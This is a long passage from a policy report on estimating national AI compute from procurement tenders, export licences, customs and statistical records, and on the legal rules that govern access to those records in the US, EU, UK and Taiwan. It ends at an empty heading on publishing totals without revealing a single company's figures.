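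Nine months later, Argonne was asking companies for ideas about a 100,000-GPU national AI centre, with private investors providing most of the money and Nvidia as an anchor partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). This could be Solstice, which would mean the project was still at an early stage in July 2026, or a separate project, which would bring the announced total to 200,000 GPUs. An analyst should count neither as installed without evidence of delivery, and should count them as one project in the buildout until there is evidence that they are separate.

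Smaller systems at national laboratories have made more progress. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux, an AMD system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was running by November 2026.

Even a completed purchase may be hard to find in the federal contract data. Outside contractors run Argonne and Oak Ridge for the Energy Department, so when a laboratory buys a supercomputer, the order can be a subcontract, and FPDS has no subcontract data. The contractor is supposed to report subcontracts of $30,000 or more to SAM.gov, but *About the Data* warns that compliance varies. Contractors have also often reported the same subcontract more than once, sometimes pushing the reported total above the value of the main contract. SAM.gov added controls against this in March 2025. Some of the government's largest AI systems may therefore have the weakest purchase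 records, and the laboratories' own technical documents are probably a better source.

### What Chinese tenders revealed

Researchers have used Chinese tenders to study whether the military and universities are buying restricted American chips. An early example is *Silicon Twist*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington non-profit C4ADS, covers universities and research institutes.

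| Study | Period | Records examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2020 | 66,000 military and defence-company purchases | 24 contracts for 97 AI chips |
| WireScreen | 2019–2025 | More than 3,800 military and government records | More than 540 name an accelerator model |
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023–2026 | Thousands of AI-related military documents | Hundreds of requests for US-designed AI hardware |
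| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | University and institute contracts | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |

CSET found about one relevant contract per 2,750 records, while one in seven of WireScreen's records names a chip. These rates aren't comparable because WireScreen presumably started from records that already looked relevant.

The model names are probably the most reliable finding. Nearly all the chips CSET identified were American designs, and it found no public orders for high-end Chinese ones. In WireScreen's data, the A100 appears in 177 records, although the United States banned its sale to China in October 2022. The H100 appears in 58. These are counts of records, and one record can cover a single chip or hundreds.

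The tenders are weaker evidence of deliveries. The Wire China notes that the records don't show whether restricted items arrived, although WireScreen's title refers to the military "acquiring" the chips. C4ADS lists a request from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards that had not yet led to an award. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That number looks too low as a measure of demand, since a single request in May 2025 was for 16 H100s. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess the scale of the military's use from their documents.

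Tenders would reveal little about China's total compute even if every order were delivered. The 2,000 accelerators estimated for the defence university's cluster would be about 0.1% of China's stock, using the earlier figure of roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Chinese procurement law also covers only government authorities, public institutions and social organisations spending public money, according to the law firm CMS, so Alibaba and Tencent can buy chips without a public tender.

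### Losing access to the records

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 military requests from 2023 and 2024, and reports that the documents are no longer accessible online. It therefore omits citations to individual requests, which makes its findings harder to check. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that China had limited or cut overseas access to databases including procurement documents, according to a summary by investingLive.

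Chinese government websites can be unreachable from abroad even when they don't deliberately block foreign users. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable, but only about 10% showed explicit blocking of foreign users. Most of the others seemed to have poor network connections. Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, also found that 22% of links to policy documents stopped working within two years, mostly because of website changes or inaccessible sites. Tenders may disappear at a different rate.

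Analysts should save a dated copy of every tender, including the attachments, when they first read it. If the number of tenders later falls, the buyer may be purchasing less or just publishing less. The records are unlikely to disappear completely, because the Chinese military wants bids from private companies and has to tell them what it needs. C4ADS was still able to analyse contracts from January 2026.

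### How much of the total is public

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* has the best available figures on ownership. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset in 2019 but about 15% in 2025. Companies owned about 80% in 2025, and the rest had mixed ownership or private owners who received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

The public share of all AI compute is probably well below 15%, because companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems. Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox systems provide a rough check for the United States. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, they would together provide 275,000 H100-equivalents. If the United States has half of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, that is less than 3% of its stock. The Energy Department described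 Solstice as the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratories, so its existing systems must be smaller. The public share seems most likely to be a few percent, unless classified systems are very large.

Procurement records therefore can't provide a national total of AI compute for the United States. They are more useful for testing other methods. When a public system's chip count is known, researchers can use it to check an estimate based on the system's electricity use. The public share of compute could be much higher in a country with few private data centres.

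### Purchases that leave no tender

Public US contract data cover only unclassified purchases. Some bodies don't report to USAspending.gov, including the Federal Reserve, the Postal Service and the Intelligence Community Management Account. Poulson, in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*, reports that the site also omits "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the military uses for AI, and puts their value at tens of billions of dollars. Much of that money presumably goes on software and research, so converting it into a number of chips would be a mistake. It is better to state that classified systems are missing from the count, or to estimate them from the total for all owners.

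When a government subsidises a company's data centre, the analyst should count the chips as private and record the public support separately. Otherwise, the same chips could end up in both the company's total and the government's. A grant to build the data centre may appear on USAspending.gov, but the company's chip order won't. Free land or cheap electricity may not appear there either.

In some countries, sovereign wealth funds are the largest gap in procurement records. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, owns the AI company Humain, which can order chips without publishing a tender. For buyers like this, US export filings and licences are a better source if the chips ship from the United States or the recipient still needs a licence.

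## Getting access to the records under United States law

Most federal contract notices are public, but agencies and companies keep nearly all the other records confidential. For each confidential record, an analyst needs to know whether another agency may see it, for what purpose, and whether anyone may publish the results. The rules vary a lot because Congress wrote them at different times for different programmes.

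| Record | Can another federal agency see it? | What can become public? |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Yes for enforcement, otherwise case by case | Totals; details only after a "national interest" decision |
| Export filing | Yes, for enforcement, statistics and other official purposes | Totals; details only after a "national interest" decision |
| Import entry | Yes, mainly for customs enforcement and statistics | Totals, plus parts of ship manifests |
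| Statistical survey | Only for statistics, if the agency promised this | Totals |
| Grid connection request | Depends on the state and the holder | Totals and some project details |
| Cloud customer record | Usually only with legal process or the customer's consent | Very little |
| Procurement record | Yes | Most of it, unless classified |

An analyst outside government is mostly limited to the last column.

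### Export licences

Under section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code), licence applications, licences and anything the Bureau of Industry and Security collects through a reporting requirement "shall be withheld from public disclosure" unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing the information is in the national interest. The rule therefore also covers the domestic sales figures and lists of remote users that exporters now submit with some applications. A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) won't get any of this, because FOIA exempts records that another law keeps secret.

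The restriction applies to public disclosure, so other agencies can still see the records. Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange the licensing information they need for that work. Agencies without an enforcement role, such as a statistical office, can receive it "on a case-by-case basis".

The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) reached a similar conclusion about an older law. It also explains that when Commerce shares data from its standard forms, the receiving agency's staff are subject to the same secrecy duties and penalties. Moving a licence file to the Census Bureau would therefore not make it easier to publish.

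The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can demand any licensing record, and so can GAO, within limits. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power to ask whether BIS still required licences for certain chips that foundries make for foreign designers, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). But a committee can't publish confidential records unless "the full committee determines" that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

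### What committee requests have made public

Early releases contained little about AI chips. In March 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data for January to March 2022. The data covered Chinese companies on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign organisations that need licences for goods that others can often buy freely. BIS responded in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that most of the licences were for low-technology goods.

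After another request from the committee, BIS published its own summary in July 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* covers 3,934 applications from 2018 to 2023:

| Decision | Applications | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | About $335 billion |
| Denied, revoked or returned without action | 1,293 | $545 billion |

BIS approved 67% of the applications but only 38% of their total value. Neither figure helps much in counting accelerators, since the approvals include exercise equipment and office furniture for Huawei. In some cases, the listed company was also only an intermediary. The committee also received data that BIS didn't publish, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

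According to the 2024 summary, BIS staff had been extracting licensing data largely by hand from a system designed mainly in 2006, then checking it for errors. BIS said it was improving its systems, but producing a regular series on accelerators would take a lot of staff time if the work were still manual.

The committee's release of November 19, 2026 is much more useful. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. The press release credits the chairman with the decision to release the information, although the law leaves that decision to the full committee. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the members did vote that day.

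The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest named buyers, here combined with their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
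| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers. Seven of the nine figures are exactly 75,000, so BIS or the sellers were probably applying a limit for each buyer and supplier. If so, the figures are a poor measure of how many chips each company wanted.

The tables are an even poorer measure of what arrived. Dated May 11, 2026, they list the chips as "approved, not shipped". An H200 is about one H100-equivalent, so full delivery would have increased China's stock, roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by almost half. But according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, later learned that several big Chinese internet companies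 had received about 10,000 H200s each.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat larger number. Inquisitr reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion in one quarter from H200 and related sales in China, which would be about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each. That is still only a tenth of the approved total, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Export approvals are easy to mistake for shipments. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" went to companies the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. The four companies had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, so his figure seems to be a share of approvals. Export filings would show how many of those chips left the United States, but those filings have separate secrecy rules.

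### The 2025 transparency law

The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (Congress, 2025) requires a yearly report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee on certain licence applications. For each application, the report must name the applicant and the end user, describe the item, and give its estimated value and the decision. It must also give the results of end-use checks. Section 1761(h) keeps all of this secret except the aggregate statistics, which the Act doesn't require BIS to publish.

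The first report was due by August 19, 2026, "subject to the availability of appropriations". There is no public sign that BIS delivered it, though BIS may have met the deadline by sending it to the committees privately.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *FY 2025 Annual Report* appears to be a separate publication. It reports that BIS granted 16 new licences to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration.

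The yearly reports would probably miss most of the chips in the November release. They cover companies that are in arms-embargoed countries and on either the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List. Being on the Pentagon's separate list, which includes Alibaba and Tencent, doesn't bring a company under the Act.

The law firm Akin Gump points out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* that Congress could already request everything the Act gives it. But the data should now arrive every year with the same contents, which makes a trend easier to follow. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer*, Luciano Racco of the law firm Foley Hoag expects the Act to make some exporters more cautious about applying for licenses, partly because the report could leak. Fewer applications after 2025 might therefore reflect the reporting requirement as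 well as lower demand.

### Export filings and import entries

Export filings fall under Title 13, the part of the US Code that governs the Census Bureau. *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits their use to "official purposes", which include enforcing export laws, investigating crimes and preparing statistics. BIS can therefore match filings to licences, and the Census Bureau can count the same shipments.

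Agencies can't normally give the filings to state governments, researchers or foreign governments. An exporter can't give them a copy of its own official filing either, so a researcher couldn't get one from Nvidia. Nvidia could presumably share sales figures from its own accounts.

The Commerce Secretary can release filings after deciding that keeping them secret "would be contrary to the national interest". The Secretary must treat confidentiality and national security as important parts of that interest, but can restrict who receives the data. It therefore looks legally possible to release filings to one research group, with penalties if the group passes the data on.

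The law has no equivalent provision for import entries. Customs officials treat an importer's prices and suppliers as confidential business information. Ship manifests are partly public, and companies such as ImportGenius and Panjiva get their US data from them. An importer can ask customs to hide its name.

Public ship manifests probably miss much of the AI hardware, because small and expensive goods often travel by air. Panjiva sued to get aircraft manifests, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2020. Truck manifests aren't public either, so racks that arrive by road from Mexico would be missing.

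### Statistical surveys

The strictest protection applies to surveys. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA) covers information that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for purely statistical purposes. The agency must use it "exclusively for statistical purposes", which means describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. Regulators and police can't use a company's answers against it. An agency employee who knowingly discloses the answers without authority faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

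If EIA conducts its proposed data-centre survey, Form EIA-872, under CIPSEA, it could include a company's accelerators in a national total. It would need the company's informed consent to share the answers for non-statistical purposes, such as telling BIS how many accelerators the company has.

The agency has to make the pledge when it collects the data. It can't add CIPSEA protection later to records it gathered for another purpose. EIA collects Form EIA-861 without this protection, for example, and publishes each utility's sales.

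### Rules that apply to several records

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information "to any extent not authorized by law". In a 1981 opinion, the Department of Justice interpreted "authorized by law" broadly. A subpoena, a suitable regulation or a proper request from a congressional committee can be enough. The Act therefore deters leaks and informal sharing, but it shouldn't stop a transfer that another statute allows.

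FOIA itself exempts confidential "commercial or financial information". Courts used to ask whether releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

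A cloud company that never publishes its chip counts could easily meet this test. A 2016 amendment also requires the agency to foresee some harm from release, though courts disagree about how much this adds to the test. The exemption would be harder to claim for numbers a company has already published, such as Meta's count of its GB200s.

Commerce refused a request for the names of export licence holders under the older law, according to a court opinion on Justia. Officials argued that the names could reveal competitively significant information when combined with other available facts. The same argument applies to AI chips, because a competitor who knows that a company has a licence might be able to guess the customer and the size of the order.

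Federal rules also protect critical energy infrastructure information, which includes engineering details that could help someone plan an attack. The network models in a grid connection study could easily qualify. A project's county, megawatts and start date are less likely to, because the definition excludes information that gives only a general location. Researchers can ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for protected material if they explain why they need it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The material could help them check a forecast, but they couldn't publish the details.

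FOIA applies only to federal agencies, but utilities and state regulators hold most grid connection requests and large-customer contracts. State public-records laws generally exempt trade secrets, and regulators can seal parts of a filing. Someone who formally joins a rate case can sometimes read the sealed parts, but can usually use them only in that case.

The Stored Communications Act generally bars a public cloud provider from voluntarily giving customers' account records to the government, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies. It allows the provider to give the same records to a university, although contracts and privacy laws might forbid this. An agency would probably need clear authority from Congress to get regular reports on named customers. Totals that don't identify any customer should be easier to obtain.

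### Why data flows into statistics and rarely out

These rules usually let a statistical agency receive identifiable records but stop it from sending them back for enforcement. BIS could give its licence files to the Census Bureau, which could link them to its own surveys of businesses. But section 9 of Title 13 lets the bureau use survey responses only for statistics, so it couldn't return the linked file. The export-control law exempts data under section 9 from its duty to share enforcement information. Export filings are an exception to the restriction on enforcement use because the government collects them for enforcement as well as statistics.

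Suppose linked records show that a company imported 20,000 accelerators but has enough computing equipment for only 8,000. Statisticians could use this to improve their estimate of installed chips, but they couldn't warn BIS that 12,000 might be missing. BIS would still have its own licence files and could ask customs for the import entries, so it would lack only the information added by the survey.

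The main argument for keeping statistical survey responses from regulators is that companies answer more honestly when regulators can't use the answers against them. The government has broken this kind of trust before. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a company's own file copies of its census forms. Congress changed the law the following year to protect such copies.

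For AI compute, this argument depends mostly on how law-abiding companies would respond. Opening statistical forms to enforcement officials would catch few smugglers, because they would probably lie on those forms too. It could also make companies like Microsoft and Google, which own far more accelerators than smugglers do, much more careful about what they report.

The secrecy of export licences has a different justification. When Congress debated the older export law in 1979, members worried that competitors would learn exporters' prices and customers' names. One member pointed out that foreign rivals would benefit most because they wouldn't have to reveal the same information. This still seems a good reason to withhold recent prices. It is a weaker reason to withhold national totals, some of which BIS published in 2024.

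Secrecy also makes outside oversight harder. Before November's release, the public couldn't see which Chinese companies had approval for large orders, or for how many chips. The records also helped outsiders check what officials had been told. According to Inquisitr, the committee said every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", so analysts can't use those ratings to tell risky sales from safe ones. Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts. A table of totals would not have shown the identical ratings or the suspected fronts.

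Committee releases are a poor substitute for regular statistics because a committee usually publishes records when they are politically useful, and it chooses which period and companies they cover. Individual survey responses should probably stay confidential, but there is a good case for publishing regular totals of licensed and shipped accelerators.

### Lawful ways to combine the records

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which includes CIPSEA, requires other agencies to make data available to statistical agencies on request, "to the extent practicable", for developing evidence. The requirement doesn't apply if a statute prohibits the sharing and leaves "no discretion on the issue". Section 1761(h) seems to leave discretion, since it allows case-by-case sharing. BIS could still object on practical grounds, and the White House budget office has been slow to write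 the regulations that would settle such disputes.

**Interagency agreements.** BIS and the Census Bureau are both part of the Commerce Department, so an agreement between them should be easier to reach than most. It would list the permitted uses, who can open the files and when the files must be deleted. The most useful fields to share would be the licence number, chip model, quantity, TPP, destination and the country of the buyer's parent company. The Census Bureau already has the export filings, so it could match them to licences and publish quarterly totals of approved and shipped accelerators, leaving out any figure that would reveal one company's sales.

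**Secure linkage.** Adding electricity data would be harder. CIPSEA lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share business data with one another for statistical work, but it doesn't extend this permission to the Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA could instead make Census staff its agents, who would be bound by its confidentiality pledge. Outside researchers can also apply to use some linked data in secure federal research centres, where officials check results before releasing them. Approval can take many months, so the centres suit a study of past years better than a quarterly estimate.

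**Conditions on exports.** BIS can make reporting a condition of permission to export, as it did in November 2026 for shipments to US-owned companies in five countries. It could require every licence holder to report how many accelerators had arrived and at which data centre. Section 1761 mentions the "compilation of useful trade statistics" as a consideration in designing such reports. The reports would cover only companies that need BIS's permission, and a later rule could end them.

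**New legislation.** The government needs a different legal authority to collect records on accelerators that never leave the United States. EIA may already have the authority to collect electricity data, because the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets it demand information from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption". It is less clear whether that authority covers chip models. Congress could remove the doubt by ordering a yearly count of accelerators under CIPSEA.

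For exports, Congress could extend the 2025 Act to all advanced chips and require BIS to publish the totals. Section 4588 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code could be a model for more detailed releases. It lets officials share some confidential information with allied governments, and publish anonymised data when they decide this is in the national security interest. Congress would also have to fund the work, since the 2025 Act allows BIS to cite a lack of money.

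## Access rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries

Statistical offices in the European Union and the United Kingdom have stronger rights to other agencies' records than American ones do. They must still protect individual companies' figures, and their rights don't cover records held by foreign governments. This is a serious limit for tracking AI compute, because a chip may be designed in one country, assembled into a server in a second and installed in a third.

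### Statistics and customs data in the EU

Regulation 223/2009, the EU's main statistics law, protects any data that could identify a company or person, even indirectly. A statistical office that collects such data for European statistics can use them only for statistics, unless the company clearly agrees to another use. This is close to the American rule for confidential surveys.

The same law gives statistical offices a right to use administrative records free of charge, while US agencies only have to share data "to the extent practicable". But the right covers only records that an office needs for European statistics, which EU laws and programmes define. A count of accelerators would probably have to become one of those statistics before the right applied. A 2024 amendment also lets the offices request data from private companies under certain conditions, so they might eventually be able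 to get cloud companies' own chip counts.

National customs authorities hold the import declarations, which are confidential under EU customs law. The authorities pass the data to statistical offices, which publish monthly totals by eight-digit product code. These totals are more reliable for the EU as a whole than for one member state, because goods that have cleared customs can cross internal borders without a new declaration. If 10,000 accelerators clear customs in Rotterdam and 8,000 of them go on to Frankfurt unrecorded, the Dutch figure will be 8,000 too high and the German figure 8,000 too low. Larger traders do report movements between member states to statistical offices, and since 2022 the offices have exchanged individual export records to check these reports.

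### EU export licences

National authorities also issue export licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under Regulation 2021/821, they send licensing data to the European Commission, which publishes a yearly report with the number and value of licences and refusals by type of item and destination. The Commission must take account of commercial secrecy and national security when it publishes.

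The report is a poor source on accelerators because it groups them with other electronics and computers and gives values instead of chip counts. The EU's control list also differs from the American one. For example, a long-standing EU threshold for computers uses the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work hardly needs. Most dual-use goods can also move between member states without a licence, so a shipment from Ireland to Spain would not appear in the data.

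### The fight over the data-centre database

The EU's data-centre database holds some of the best records anywhere for estimating compute, but outsiders can't see the entries. Operators report each site's name, owner, municipality, opening date, energy use and installed IT power. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines installed IT power as the combined nominal demand of the equipment in the computer rooms. With that figure, an analyst wouldn't have to guess how full a building is. Operators who can't determine it may report the site's maximum capacity instead, but must state which figure they used.

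The Commission can see every entry, and each national government can see those for its own territory. Article 5(5) of the regulation requires both to keep individual entries confidential, and only national and EU totals become public. Statistical offices may reuse the aggregated data but apparently not the individual entries, although their general right to administrative records might give them access to those.

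Article 5(5) makes every entry in the database secret. This is odd because the underlying directive requires member states to make operators publish much of the same information, except where the law protects trade secrets.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced the clause to industry lobbying. The Commission's December 2023 draft already limited publication to aggregated data. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then each proposed the same wording, which would also block freedom-of-information requests. The final text included it almost word for word. The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reported that the Commission rejected the accusation of "ad verbatim copy-pasting". An EU official told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal.

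Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* adds that the public interest in information about emissions overrides commercial interests. It is unclear how much this would help someone counting chips, because exhaust from backup generators is clearly an emission, but installed IT power, the more useful figure, is only indirectly related to emissions.

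According to the journalists' sources, the Commission argues internally for secrecy because operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. That could be true, but reporting has been poor even with secrecy. Most eligible sites still hadn't reported, and the Commission considered just 80% of the data it received reliable.

Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause in May 2026. The Commission chose a smaller change in its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), which kept entries confidential except for what appears on a new public label for each site. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July version of the label, which grades PUE and water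 efficiency from A to G and also covers energy sources and readiness to reuse waste heat.

The Commission published the scheme on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in August 2027.

The labels will be of little use for measuring compute. An A for PUE means 1.15 or less, which narrows one input for estimating the number of chips from electricity use. But an analyst would still need the site's electricity use, and a 1 MW site and a 500 MW site could both get an A. The March draft's provision for data centres still under construction may be more useful. Their operators could volunteer the figures they expect after two years of operation, which would give officials some data on the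 buildout.

Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that efficiency ratios hide each site's real demands on the grid and water supply. The group had spent a year requesting the underlying data in all 27 member states and from the Commission, according to its *Data Centre Silence* (2026). It has now taken its case to the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention. The committee isn't a court, so a finding against the EU wouldn't release the data by itself.

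Journalists and researchers are estimating figures that officials already hold for many sites. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a new database of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries, compiled from commercial data, planning documents and satellite images. The database could help an analyst find sites, but its energy figures are estimates, so they can't replace the metered data.

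### The United Kingdom

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax and customs authority, has a duty of confidentiality under a 2005 law. Its staff can share information only for HMRC's own work or when a specific exception applies, such as consent, a court order or another statute. An official who wrongly discloses information that identifies a person or company can go to prison for up to two years.

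Unlike US customs, HMRC publishes the names of companies that import or export goods under each product code, month by month. The lists don't include values or quantities. If five importers were listed under the code for processing units in a month when imports under that code totalled £600 million, an analyst would know which companies might have bought AI servers but not how much each had spent.

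The Digital Economy Act 2017 created two further routes, known as gateways.

**Research.** A UK public authority may give data to researchers if it first removes anything that identifies a person or company. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit the researchers, the project and whoever processes the data. The authority that holds the data can still refuse to share it. Removing names does little to anonymise data on accelerators, because the biggest sites are so distinctive. For example, a site with 23,040 GB300s would be recognisable as the one Nscale plans in Loughton.

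**Statistics.** The Act lets public authorities share identifiable data with the Statistics Authority, whose executive office is the Office for National Statistics (ONS). It also lets the Statistics Authority demand data it needs for its work, with different consequences for different holders:

- A government department, including HMRC, can decline if it explains why. The Statistics Authority can then put the exchange before Parliament.
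- Other public bodies and companies generally have to comply or face a fine. Small businesses are exempt.

The power over companies could matter most for AI compute. The ONS could apparently require a large cloud company to hand over existing records of its accelerators in the UK, or use an older law on trade statistics to run a compulsory survey. US officials might need new legislation to do the same. But the power covers only information the company has, and a British subsidiary that rents space to its American parent may not know which chips are in the racks.

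The UK's confidentiality rule for statistics is somewhat weaker than the American one because it has exceptions for criminal investigations and the intelligence services. Companies might therefore answer a British survey more cautiously, although the Office for National Statistics would have good reason to resist any use of the data that damaged trust in its surveys.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most useful Asian jurisdiction because it exports so many accelerators, including many that never pass through the United States. An export declaration lists the exporter, the foreign buyer, the product code, the quantity, the value and the destination. If the goods are on Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities, the exporter also needs a permit, and the application names the end user and end use. Taiwan bases that list largely on the EU's, so its codes won't always match the American ones.

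Taiwanese customs officers must keep declarations secret, with exceptions for tax, court and investigative bodies. Customs can also give other government agencies data for statistics, without company names. The statistics exception seems to be meant for Taiwan's own agencies. A foreign government would need an agreement or special approval, and would find it hard to match records without names.

| Record | Holder | Lawful reuse | Publication |
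|---|---|---|---|
| EU import declaration | National customs authority | Customs enforcement, official statistics | Monthly totals by product code |
| EU dual-use licence | National licensing authority | Export control, the Commission's report | Yearly number and value by type of item and destination |
| EU data-centre entry | Commission and the site's national government | Energy policy; statistics from aggregated data | National and EU totals, with site labels due in 2027 |
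| UK customs declaration | HMRC | HMRC's work, official statistics, accredited research without names | Monthly totals and traders' names |
| UK company's own records | The company | Official statistics, if the Statistics Authority demands them | Totals |
| Taiwanese export declaration | Taiwan's customs administration | Customs enforcement, statistics without names | Monthly totals |

### Why customs cooperation rarely produces statistics

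When a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia, Taiwan has the export declaration, Malaysia has the import declaration, and the United States may have the licence. Comparing the two countries' published totals (mirror statistics) can reveal a gap, but explaining it usually requires the individual records.

Customs authorities exchange individual records, mostly to investigate suspected offences. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement sets out the basic terms. A customs authority can ask another for details of a particular declaration if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the declaration and has already made its own checks. The other authority can refuse on several grounds. If it provides the details, the requesting authority can use them only for the purpose it stated, unless the other authority agrees to other uses. Authorities could not use this procedure to request every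 declaration for AI servers in 2026.

These limits help prevent foreign rivals from learning exporters' prices and customers. But two governments can agree to share data for statistics when both benefit. Since 1990 the United States and Canada have exchanged import data, and each uses the other's figures to measure its own exports. EU statistical offices go further and exchange individual records, although they all work under one confidentiality law.

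### Matching a US licence to Taiwanese exports

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 16,000 accelerators to a Malaysian company. The accelerators ship directly from Taiwan, so there is no US export filing and BIS can't routinely see how many have left. Taiwan's export declarations show 1,500 servers going to the same buyer. At eight accelerators per server, that is 12,000 accelerators, or 75% of the number licensed. But if 300 of the servers contain no accelerators, only 9,600 have shipped, or 60%.

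To find out which is right, and to do it for every licence, the two governments would need to agree on several things:

- **A shared identifier.** Exporters in Taiwan would write the BIS licence number on the declaration. Matching by company name would be much less reliable, since the licence might name Nvidia while a Taiwanese server maker files the declaration.
- **A common unit.** The declaration would need a field for the number and model of accelerators, because the product code and the number of servers don't give either.
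- **The data each side sends.** BIS could send only licence numbers, and Taiwan could return the number of accelerators shipped under each. Neither side would have to reveal prices, and Taiwan wouldn't have to send customers' names.
- **Timing and corrections.** Both sides would need the same cut-off date and a way to handle cancelled or amended declarations.
- **Publication.** They would have to decide who can approve a published total, since either government might consider it sensitive.

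The hardest question would be whether BIS could use the results for enforcement. If the match shows 9,600 accelerators against a licence for 16,000, the other 6,400 may not have shipped. If it shows 18,000, someone may have broken the law, and BIS would want to investigate. Taiwanese companies would be more willing to accept a scheme limited to statistics. Under such a scheme, a statistical office should probably do the matching and give BIS only totals that cover many licences. BIS could still make an ordinary enforcement request when it had its own evidence about a particular sale.

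To make the agreement lawful, Taiwan would also have to authorise the transfer under its customs secrecy rules, and BIS would have to confirm that US law lets it share licence details abroad. The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so the institutes that represent them would sign the agreement, as they have done for customs assistance.

Even a perfect match would only show that the accelerators left Taiwan for Malaysia. To learn whether they arrived and stayed, the two governments would need Malaysia's import and export declarations too.

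## Publishing totals without revealing one company's figures

A statistical office that has lawfully combined these records must still keep each company's figures confidential when it publishes a total. In most industries this is easy because hundreds of companies contribute. It is harder for AI compute because Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators and a few technology companies own most of the largest sites. Even a national total can therefore be close to one company's figure.

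### The standard tests

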